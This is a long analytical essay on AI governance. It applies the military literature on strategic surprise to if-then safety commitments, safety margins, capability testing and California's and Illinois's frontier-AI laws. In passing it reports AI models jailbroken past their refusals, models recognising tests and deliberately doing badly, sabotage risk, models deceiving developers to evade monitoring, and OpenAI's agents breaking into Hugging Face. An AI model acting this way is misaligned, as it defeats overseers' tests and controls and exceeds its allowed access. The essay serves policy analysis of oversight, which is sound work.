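# Designing AI governance that does not depend on timely warning

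## Strategic surprise and what it takes for a warning to be timely

AI governance is the laws, company rules and public institutions that people use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it protects people only if danger shows itself while there is still time to act. For example, developers test new models for dangerous abilities, regulators collect incident reports, and companies promise stronger safeguards once a model proves able to do certain things. A warning is timely when people produce it, believe it and act on it early enough to prevent or reduce the harm.

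Scholars of war have argued for decades about how far a state can count on such warning. They study strategic surprise, which is a development with large consequences that decision-makers are unprepared for, whether or not there were signs of it beforehand. According to *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, scholars coined the term during the Cold War, when they feared an unexpected nuclear strike, and used it for surprise attacks by states.

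Two schools grew out of this work. The orthodox school holds that some strategic surprise is inevitable, because governments can reduce the obstacles to warning but cannot remove them. The reformist school holds that better collection, analysis and organisation can prevent most strategic surprise. Ariel Levite, a critic of the orthodox school, named it. Its best-known defender, the American political scientist Richard Betts, called his critics revisionists.

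### The steps of a timely warning

Before a warning does anyone any good, six things have to happen in order:

1. A sign of the danger exists.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone reads it correctly.
4. The people with power to act believe that reading.
5. They act.
6. The action takes effect before the harm arrives.

A failure at any step wastes the earlier ones. If each of the six steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, provided the earlier ones did, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If leaders believe a correct reading only half the time, and the other five steps stay at 90 per cent, the figure falls to about 30 per cent. Flawless detection and analysis (steps two and three) would then raise it only to about 36 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why the dispute between the schools focuses so heavily on where in the chain warnings fail.

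Warning signs seem to be plentiful. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) follows Betts in holding that accurate signals will always be in the pipeline before a significant failure. "Usually" is safer than "always", since historians search for signals after the event, when they know what to look for. *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack* (O'Rourke, 1983), a review of two books on the subject, adds that officials close to the incoming information have usually reached a correct interpretation. That interpretation tends to sit low in the organisation, among many wrong ones. Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 book on Pearl Harbor founded the modern study of strategic surprise, called the true indications signals and the misleading ones noise.

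Warning signs are hard to interpret correctly even when nobody has hidden them. Azar Gat's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists reasons other than a planned attack for an army to mass on a border. It may be bluffing to win a concession, holding an exercise, trying to win support at home, or preparing for an attack it fears. Often one of these explanations is true, and no war follows.

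When real dangers are rare, it can be reasonable to disbelieve any single warning. Suppose an indicator catches 99 per cent of real dangers and gives a false alarm on only 1 per cent of ordinary days. If a real danger is present on one day in a thousand, the indicator will give about ten false alarms for every true one, so a leader who ignores any given alarm will be right about ten times in eleven. O'Rourke mentions an American command that warned Washington of a North Korean attack more than 1,200 times in the year before the attack came.

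### Why Betts thought failure inevitable

Betts (1978) gave the classic statement of the orthodox view in *Analysis, War, and Decision*. He wrote after the Vietnam War and a round of congressional inquiries into the American intelligence agencies, when plans to reorganise the agencies were popular, and he thought the plans addressed the wrong problem. In his account, leaders make most of the worst mistakes, the analysts who interpret information make them occasionally, and the people who collect it seldom do. He argued that leaders dismiss correct estimates and that their own assumptions shape the analysis they receive, so he refused to separate intelligence failure from policy failure.

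*Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) sets out at length three obstacles to accurate analysis that Betts named. The first is ambiguity of evidence. When there is too much information, too little, or it conflicts, people fill the gaps with intuition. The second is ambivalence of judgment, Betts's term for analysts' tendency to hedge when they face such evidence. A leader learns little new from a hedged estimate and can pick out the part that suits his policy. The third is the atrophy of reforms. New procedures take time, effort and money, and they gradually fall out of use unless the people who use intelligence get some tangible benefit from them.

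None of this would make failure inevitable if some better procedure could remove the obstacles. Betts therefore went through the usual proposals and found a price attached to each:

- Assuming the worst makes every threat look equally serious, so that sensitivity to the real ones falls while costs rise.
- Merging agencies ends some duplication, but rivalry returns inside the new structure and there are fewer independent views.
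- Putting several competing opinions before a leader guards against a single blind spot. It also adds to the ambiguity and lets him choose the opinion he already held.
- Appointing a devil's advocate produces dissent on schedule, which colleagues learn to discount, including on the day when the dissenter is right.
- Training leaders to notice their own biases asks for time and reflection that few of them can spare.

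Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, extends the list. In a review of it, Dujmovic (2007) picks out the trade-offs between accuracy and speed and between sharing information and keeping it secret. Governments tend to move back and forth on these trade-offs. The Federation of American Scientists repeats an example from Betts in its notice of the book. After a spy scandal in the 1990s, overseers wanted tighter limits on who saw sensitive reports, but after the attacks of September 2001, the leading recommendation was to share more.

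Betts argued that failure is inevitable in the long run. He accepted that modest reforms make error less likely but denied that any reform could eliminate it, and concluded that governments need some tolerance for disaster. That claim is weaker than his title suggests and easier to defend. It leaves open how often warning fails and how far a determined government could reduce that rate, and case studies of famous failures cannot settle either question.

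### The reformist reply

Reformists can start from that weakness. A warning that works tends to destroy the evidence that it worked. Betts himself quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who points out that if analysts predict an attack and the attacker calls it off because he has lost surprise, the prediction looks false. Such successes go unrecorded or are recorded as false alarms, while disasters lead to inquiries and many books.

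Gat's evidence has this problem because it leaves out attacks that good warning deterred. He lists thirteen wars and invasions between 1904 and 1990 that opened with a surprise attack, maintains that the list includes every attempt of the century, and finds that all of them succeeded. He knows the objection that attackers wait until the defender is off guard, and answers that an unbroken record among the attacks that went ahead is still astonishing. It may be, but the record measures how well attackers choose their moment.

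Avner Barnea, replying to Gat in INSS's *Strategic Surprise* (2025), adds that warning has sometimes clearly succeeded. He writes that Israel's foreign intelligence service foresaw the fall of the Shah of Iran a year ahead, and that the government used the year to stockpile oil. American and British intelligence told Ukraine that Russia would invade in 2022 and gave the date. The Ukrainian example only partly supports his point, because he also says that Ukraine's leaders disregarded the warning, which is the failure Betts would have predicted.

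Barnea's best argument is that Israel's failure in October 2023 does not show that reforms it never tried are useless. Official inquiries recommended an independent intelligence adviser to the prime minister in 1974 and a unit to integrate the agencies' assessments in 2003, but he says Israel carried out neither proposal. He contrasts Israel with the United States, which has reformed its agencies dozens of times since 1947. The strategist Colin Gray drew the opposite lesson from the American record. In *Transformation and Strategic Surprise* (2005), a paper for the US Army War College, he held that a century of reorganisation and new technology had had no appreciable effect on the danger, and offered September 2001 as proof. This also goes too far, because one terrible failure shows that reform did not eliminate the risk, which few reformers claimed it would, but is very weak evidence about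 whether the risk fell.

Relying on warning also saves money, because a country that trusts its intelligence can keep a small army and call up reserves when it needs them. Without that trust, it must pay for readiness every year, even when nothing happens, and Barnea points out that this spending comes at the expense of economic growth and civilian welfare.

In its strongest form, the reformist position holds that particular failures had particular causes, that a government can correct many of them, that the visible record understates how often warning works, and that the alternative is expensive. It does not promise perfect foresight. Gat, in a response printed with Barnea's INSS article, concedes much of this. He denies that surprise is nearly inevitable and agrees that no country can stay on high alert forever. He says warning comes in degrees. In 1973 Israeli intelligence judged that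 Syria was not heading for war, yet its reports on the Syrian build-up led the army to increase its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, and he believes the front would have fallen without them. He asks for a minimum of preparedness that prevents total catastrophe if the precise warning never comes.

Barnea reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He wants analysts to weigh the impact of an attack separately from its probability, and commanders to raise the alert when the probability looks low but the impact would be severe. This is sensible advice, and commanders who follow it are preparing for the chance that their intelligence is wrong.

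The remaining disagreement is about where additional effort would do the most good. Monitoring means any activity meant to reveal a danger, such as capability tests, reporting duties, audits and incident reports. It helps people notice and interpret warning signs. If warnings mostly fail at those stages, the reformists are right to ask for more monitoring. But if warnings mostly fail because leaders do not believe them or do not act on them, more monitoring will produce more reports that leaders set aside, unless a rule made in advance requires them to respond.

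### Planning for the effects of surprise

Betts used his diagnosis to advise military planners to hedge, which means taking measures that reduce harm whether or not a warning arrives. He had already used the term in the title of an article, *Hedging Against Surprise Attack* (1981). In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) argued that such attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings they get, and that no planner can rule out some of the resulting dangers. A state could respond by keeping more forces than it needs, which he took to be the Soviet solution. Otherwise, it has to make sure that its existing forces can come into action in time.

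The reasoning is easiest to see in terms of lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the harm. Protection arrives in time only if

lead time ≥ time to decide + time for the measures to take effect.

Better monitoring gives a government more warning time, and preparation shortens the time it needs to respond. NATO, the alliance whose defence of Western Europe most concerned Betts, would have needed a long time to respond. O'Rourke cites a study from the late 1970s that found full readiness would take most of a week after political authorisation, which had to come from many capitals. Betts recommended preparing firing positions and altering the terrain beforehand so that troops could respond faster. With such work done, a government that believes a warning late may still have time to act, but when there is no lead time, only measures already in place help.

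Gray wrote that "surprise effect, not surprise, is the challenge." The enemy controls whether and when a surprise comes, but the victim has much influence over its effects. Planners should therefore spend less effort on preventing surprise altogether and more on limiting its worst possible effects. Because nobody can design the right military force for an unknown future, Gray advised a rule of minimum regrets, which means getting the few biggest decisions right enough, staying adaptable, and accepting only small errors.

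The distinction between surprise and its effect comes from the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who noticed that an attack can overwhelm even a defender who fully expects it. A warning therefore does not protect a defender who lacks the means to respond.

Gray supports his case with strategic reasoning and selected examples, but does not measure how much damage preparation prevents. He says most surprises leave the victim able to recover, but that a large nuclear attack might be an exception. Planning for effects assumes that someone will still be able to carry out the plan. He also admits that recovery can depend on luck, as in 1940 and 1941, when water and distance gave Britain and the Soviet Union time that France did not have.

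### How far the military analogy carries over to AI

The literature on strategic surprise is mostly about an enemy who hides a plan. AI developers, however, are often surprised by their own systems. A model may turn out to have an ability that nobody intended to give it, and then there is no plan to steal or informer to recruit.

Some of the orthodox argument still applies when there is no enemy. Evidence can be ambiguous, false alarms can do harm, and leaders can be reluctant to believe bad news. Gray's sources of surprise include the "normal accidents" of complex systems, which are failures caused by the way a system's parts interact. Barnea discusses what he calls diffuse surprises, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, where signs existed but observers did not recognise that they pointed to an imminent upheaval. Both ideas fit an unexpected AI capability better than the idea of a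 surprise attack does.

Other parts carry over badly to AI, some making warning look harder than it is and others making it look easier. A developer can inspect its own system's internals, test it repeatedly and delay its release, whereas an intelligence service cannot do these things to a foreign general staff. This difference favours the reformists. But the claim that accurate signals usually exist comes from cases in which armies had to move men and supplies to a frontier, mostly in plain view. An ability that first appears after release, when users combine a model with new tools, may give no comparable sign beforehand, in which case the chain of warning fails at its first step. Gray also thought technological surprise improbable but was nearly certain that someone would use familiar technologies in surprising ways, and AI policy has to allow for both kinds of surprise.

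Some AI risks still involve a hidden enemy. Criminals and hostile states that misuse AI will conceal their intentions, as attackers always have, and if a model behaved differently in testing than in use, its developer would face something like deception.

The military debate offers AI policy more useful questions than answers. AI governance strategies differ in how much they depend on someone detecting a danger, believing the warning and acting on it. Trigger-based strategies use if-then commitments, which require a developer to have specified safeguards in place if a model shows a specified capability. These commitments are meant to settle belief and action in advance, but someone still has to detect the capability. Monitoring-based strategies concentrate on detection. A hedging strategy seeks protection that works without a warning, through resilience (a society's ability to withstand a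 harm, limit it and recover), response capacity that governments build before an emergency, and commitments that they can later reverse without unacceptable losses. Critics of hedging object to paying for precautions, or restricting a useful technology, before anyone can point to a concrete danger.

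## If-then commitments and their dependence on detection

Trigger-based strategies depend on if-then commitments, which can be company promises or legal rules. Each commitment names a capability and the safeguards it requires. If a model has that capability before the safeguards are ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or stops building it, until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explained it at length in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. He calls the capability a tripwire. Developers whose models do not reach it pay for tests and otherwise carry on as usual.

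Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in 2024, and sixteen companies then announced that they would write similar frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

### A worked example

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of them would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model. He therefore sets the tripwire at a model's ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes suggest that this person might have a college education, $50,000 and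 six months, but no deep expertise. They also suggest that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 per cent.

A developer whose model has this ability may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or keep the model.

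Both duties are difficult. When Karnofsky wrote, users could "jailbreak" models by using certain patterns of dialogue to get around their refusals, and anyone who has the weights can undo the training behind those refusals. He argues for committing in advance because of this difficulty. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) reserves tripwires for dangers whose safeguards are costly or slow to prepare. If a quick, cheap fix exists, he thinks developers should apply it as soon as the risk looks somewhat plausible.

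The ideal test would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody could responsibly run it, so the Carnegie Endowment paper describes a range of substitutes:

- Participants attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty on a safe stand-in, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between people. This is expensive and slow.
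- A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices by text chat. The transcripts show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and testers can turn them into quick questions for real models.
- Testers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, or check whether it helps people to answer them. This was the most common method in 2024.

The question sets are much easier than the task they stand in for, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a useful adviser to a weapon-maker, but one that does well may or may not be. Developers can therefore rely on these tests only while their models fail them. To prepare for when models pass, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. One would require the model to guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making the weapon.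 If a model passed, developers would have no practical way left to rule out the capability, and he argues that they should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

### Why people who disagree can sign

If-then commitments appeal mainly because people can sign them without agreeing on how near the danger is. Those who expect dangerous models next year can sign because they expect the safeguards to follow soon, and those who expect such models in thirty years, or never, can sign because they expect to pay for little more than tests.

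The commitment also helps with planning. Testers get a definite question to answer, and a developer can forecast when its models will reach the tripwire and work back from that date. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's statement that its security and safety teams had to greatly expand hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

The signatories still have to agree on where the tripwire lies and which test results count as crossing it, so part of their disagreement about danger is likely to become a disagreement about tests. This is still progress, because test results can settle some of that narrower disagreement, and people who doubt the danger would not accept immediate restrictions at all.

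### Where detection can come too late

Even with a commitment in place, four things have to happen in time.

**Someone has to foresee the danger.** Karnofsky sketches six tripwires: coaching novices to make chemical or biological weapons, helping a moderately resourced state make far more damaging ones, making professional persuasion much cheaper, strengthening such a state's cyber operations, speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software flaws, and automating AI research. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He left out dangers that society could contain after the first incidents, such as fraud, where banks would improve their defences.

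Lists of tripwires vary. OpenAI decided in 2025 to deal with political persuasion through its terms of service and by watching for violations, Fortune (2025) reported. Karnofsky concedes that any list may also miss the danger that matters most, but he replies that many dangers call for the same safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, so preparing for the listed ones gives some protection against the rest. That protection depends on the safeguards existing, and the commitment does not require a developer to build them if its models cross none of the listed tripwires.

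**Someone has to run the test early enough.** Models improve between tests, but testing more often can make each test less thorough. Anthropic at first tested every three months. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges finishing one round three days late and says the extra days allowed better testing. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months because the three-month schedule had led teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness.

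**The test has to draw out what the model can do.** A model that fails a test may pass with a different prompt, further training or better tools. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, although it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Tests can also overestimate the abilities of a model trained on similar problems. A newer worry is that models can tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

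This step is even harder with open-weight models, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and cannot recall them. The last test before publication has to account for every improvement that users might make afterwards.

**The developer has to build the safeguards in the time left.** Karnofsky described reliable protection against jailbreaks as an open research problem, with no guarantee of when it would be solved. Even a more modest project can take months. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its defences against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays bounties to for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October, almost three months ahead of target. This one component still took seven and a half months, even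 though the company already had a technical plan for it.

### How large the safety margin has to be

Developers can allow for late detection by choosing a warning level below the tripwire and starting work on safeguards when a model reaches it. The gap between the two levels is a safety margin that gives developers lead time.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold margin between the warning level and the dangerous level, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. It also called for a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that narrowly missed the warning level at one test could have nearly four times the effective compute by the next, which left a factor of about 1.5 for growth during the evaluation. The margin did not have to cover the time needed to build safeguards, because Anthropic had promised to pause if they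 were not ready.

If development continues while engineers build the safeguards, the margin has to cover that time as well. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level on the day of a test. The developer learns nothing until the next test, then needs time to run and interpret it, and only then starts building. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the safeguards will be ready before the model reaches the tripwire only if

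margin ≥ 2^((test interval + evaluation time + time to build safeguards) / doubling time).

Suppose these three periods last 3, 1 and 6 months, for a total of 10 months. One available measure for the doubling time is the length of task that leading models can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that this length has recently doubled about every four months, compared with about every seven months earlier. At the faster rate, it doubles two and a half times in 10 months, so the tripwire has to be about 5.7 times the warning level. At the slower rate, about 2.7 times is enough. These numbers are illustrative, as are the variations below.

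| Test interval, evaluation, building (months) | Margin if capability doubles every 4 months | Margin if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 6 | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 6, 1, 6 | 9.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 3, 1, 12 | 16 times | 4.9 times |
| 3, 1, 0 (safeguards already built) | 2 times | 1.5 times |

The margin in the last row is what a developer would need if it stopped all further development as soon as the evaluation was complete. A developer that will not promise to stop can hedge by building the safeguards before any test result requires them, which puts it in the same position.

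The required margin depends heavily on the speed of progress. Halving the doubling time squares the margin, so 5.7 times becomes 32. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on a broad index of capability had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The index does not measure task length, so the figure cannot be used directly in the formula, but it suggests that a margin that is adequate when a developer sets it can be too small a year later.

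The formula also assumes smooth growth on a measure that tracks the danger. Task length is a poor guide to how well a model can advise weapon-makers, and effective compute is a different measure, so Anthropic's factor of six and the 5.7 above are not comparable. Growth may also not be smooth, and Anthropic's risk report lists sudden changes with scale as another limitation. Nobody yet knows how to measure a safety margin reliably. Anthropic dropped its fixed margin in October 2024. It reported that its methods could not confidently predict the distance to a threshold, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin.

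### Acting when nobody can rule a capability out

Developers can also reverse the burden of proof. Under a strict tripwire, a developer adds safeguards when it has evidence that a model has the capability. A "cannot rule out" rule instead requires safeguards unless the developer has good evidence that the model lacks it. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024, when it replaced preset tests with a requirement to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

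If-then commitments become less dependent on detection when safeguards apply even if tests are ambiguous, unfinished or too easy, as they now do, because a developer does not have to wait for a clear sign of danger. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and had already promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The trigger for a report was therefore general capability, which is much easier to observe than the dangerous capability it replaced. OpenAI similarly announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, based on preliminary evidence that its Astra model "may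 meet" its highest threshold for cyber capability.

The rule still depends on detection in two ways. First, someone must have named the danger, since nobody tries to rule out a capability that is not on the list. Second, testers must be able to tell when their tests are too weak. If a model performs poorly because the developer used poor prompts, the developer may sincerely conclude that it has ruled the capability out. The rule would not prevent this mistake, because it protects only against doubt that the testers recognise.

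A rule that requires safeguards unless a tripwire capability has been ruled out also needs a limit. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky expects that it will probably never be possible to rule one out completely, so the rule, taken literally, would require safeguards on every model. Someone has to decide how much doubt is enough to require them, and under a voluntary policy the company that wants to sell the model decides.

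The new rule also weakens the bargain between optimists and pessimists. The optimists agreed to the original commitment because they expected to pay only for tests until a model showed the dangerous ability. Under the new rule they start paying for safeguards when the tests stop being reassuring, which could be years before any danger exists. The cost may be considerable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. The rule is still worth having for catastrophic harms, because the alternative is to treat a test that can no longer detect the danger as evidence of safety. But its supporters should admit that it places a heavier burden on the optimists than the original commitment did.

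### What the company frameworks require

The company frameworks combine tripwires, margins and judgment in different proportions. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which it has since revised, defined "critical capability levels" and planned early-warning tests that a model would trigger some margin before reaching them. Karnofsky noted that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, the company did not specify which safeguards each level required and would instead decide case by case.

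Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping people with basic technical training make known types, and replacing the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI systems that can automate research, especially AI research.

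For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the threshold for basic weapons help, it commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections, including automatic filters, access controls and bounties for jailbreaks. At the research threshold, it plans, among other things, to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting them alone. To meet them, a developer would need to argue convincingly that even users backed by leading states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

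A model meets the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible main cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so systems that used to improve ninefold in a year by some measure would have to improve 81-fold. Because expected progress counts, the company can act on a forecast, as it did in November 2026, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

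Anthropic has dropped its general pledge to pause and now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model beyond the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Before continuing, it must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It must then delay until it matches their precautions. Anthropic can still pause at other times, and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without any incident prompting the delay. But outsiders cannot count on a pause except in the two situations, so a safety margin has to cover the time needed to build safeguards.

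Anthropic also publishes a general risk report every three to six months. If the company concludes that a model it already uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when the company reaches that conclusion, so late detection also delays the analysis.

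Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which leaves the "then" half of the commitment weak. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in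 August 2026.

By November, OpenAI had added requirements that apply whether or not a named capability has been detected. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also layers its protections so that if one fails, others can limit the harm or alert staff. OpenAI made these changes after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and it concluded that isolating capable models should not be its only protection. Keeping models off the internet during training limits harm even if every test has missed a dangerous ability, whereas monitoring helps only if it catches the behaviour and someone intervenes in time.

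## The case for better monitoring

If-then commitments fail when nobody detects the capability that should trigger them. Reformists can reply that detection has been weak because few people have worked on it and developers have been free to decide how much of it to allow, and that money and law can change both. In March 2024, TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that METR, which had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government, had 20 employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worried that lawmakers and executives were relying on safety tests that did not yet exist.

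Later that year, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) complained in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* that testing for dangers received very little money compared with building more capable systems. All such testing was voluntary at the time, and they feared that competition would lead developers to cut it short. They noted that METR had tested OpenAI's o1 model with far fewer resources than METR's own example protocol treated as conservative.

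These facts help the reformists only if more testing would make a large difference. Bova and his colleagues wrote equations that show how large that difference could be.

### What a set of tests can measure

Bova and colleagues rate danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and place each test on it according to the severity of the danger that the test can detect. Testers can't see an AI system's true level, so they estimate it as the highest level at which any test has found a danger. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

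How far it falls short depends on how thoroughly the tests cover the scale. Let k stand for this coverage, the rate at which tests detect danger per level. Suppose a system's true level is y, and consider the chance that the tests have found nothing above some lower level x. Divide the stretch between x and y into many short pieces. In a piece of length d, the tests find the danger with a probability of about k × d, and otherwise miss it. Multiplying the chances of a miss in every piece gives

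chance of finding nothing above x = e^(−k(y − x)),

where e is about 2.718. If coverage varies along the scale, the total coverage between x and y replaces k(y − x).

It follows that once a system is well up the scale, the estimate trails the truth by about 1/k levels on average. The gap persists as the system improves, because only tests above its old level can reveal the improvement, and some of them miss. The chance that testers have noticed a system at level y crossing a danger threshold T is

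1 − e^(−k(y − T)).

A test for the dangerous level gives no signal when a system reaches that level, and the signal grows only as the system moves beyond it. The test can therefore confirm danger but cannot give advance warning, so developers need a warning level below the tripwire.

### What extra testing buys

Suppose testers begin with a coverage of 0.5 per level and then double it twice.

| Coverage per level (k) | Average shortfall of the estimate | Chance of having noticed, one level past the threshold | Chance of having noticed, two levels past |
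|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 levels | 39% | 63% |
| 1 | 1 level | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 0.5 levels | 86% | 98% |

The last column gives the chance that a developer learns in time if it sets its warning level two levels below the real danger. Coverage has just as large an effect on lead time. If systems climb one level every six months, testers with the thinnest coverage need about 28 months after a crossing to have a 90 per cent chance of noticing it, while testers with four times the coverage need about seven.

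Bova and colleagues assume that a test that has missed an ability will keep missing it, so the extra coverage has to come from new tests rather than from running the same ones more often.

One simulation compared two testing programmes, one with four times the coverage of the other, and put the danger threshold at level 5. With even coverage across the scale, the weaker programme still had less than a 10 per cent chance of missing the crossing. When it did detect the crossing, it was about 1.5 levels late on average, compared with 0.5 for the stronger programme. Coverages of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results.

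In the next simulation, the researchers cut coverage above level 6 to 0.1, as might happen if testers could not afford to design harder tests. The weaker programme's chance of missing the crossing rose to 40 per cent, while the stronger programme's was about 10 per cent. When the researchers moved the threshold into the thinly covered region, both programmes missed the crossing more than 80 per cent of the time.

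With most of its tests above level 6, the stronger programme still had a good chance of eventually detecting the crossing, but it did so about one level later, and its testers could not follow the system's approach to the threshold. The researchers therefore recommend dividing a testing budget between dangers just beyond current systems and more severe ones. They also simulated a budget that shrinks as competition grows. The estimates were good at first but fell far behind just past the threshold, so a period of accurate testing could persuade people that they understood the danger shortly before they lost track of it.

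The simulations illustrate a mechanism and do not measure how well anyone tests today. The researchers concede that nobody can yet calculate coverage from real test results, and that their stronger assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Their simplest version also assumes that the same spending buys the same coverage at every level, although tests for severe dangers probably cost more. If a system deliberately does badly when it recognises a test, many tests can miss the same danger, and adding similar ones will help much less than the table suggests. The researchers also list motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing, because staff under a deadline may dismiss an early sign of danger as a false alarm. Betts would have recognised that problem, and better tests do not solve it. The reformists' main point still holds, because adding coverage where it is thin should shorten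 the delay considerably.

### What the law can make developers reveal

Several governments have founded institutes that test AI systems for dangers, including threats to national security. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. Such an institute can draw on government knowledge of weapons and hostile states, but if it needs a developer's consent to run tests, the developer decides what it can examine and for how long.

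In the European Union, consent has mattered less since August 2026, when the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover more of the chain of warning than a reporting duty does, because the body that finds the danger can also act on it.

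American states have relied mainly on disclosure. The text of California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that not all developers were voluntarily reporting enough to protect the public. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including their capability thresholds, and comply with it;
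- summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

The summaries on internal use are the most valuable for early warning, because a company can use a model for months before the public knows it exists. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Developers of any size that train such models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

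The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, however. Short of a catastrophe, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A near miss counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in that way. Near misses provide warning with the least harm, so a reformist should want the definition widened.

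The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps California's definition but shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. From January 2028, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), finds no such duty in California's law or in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and also has no whistleblower provisions. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

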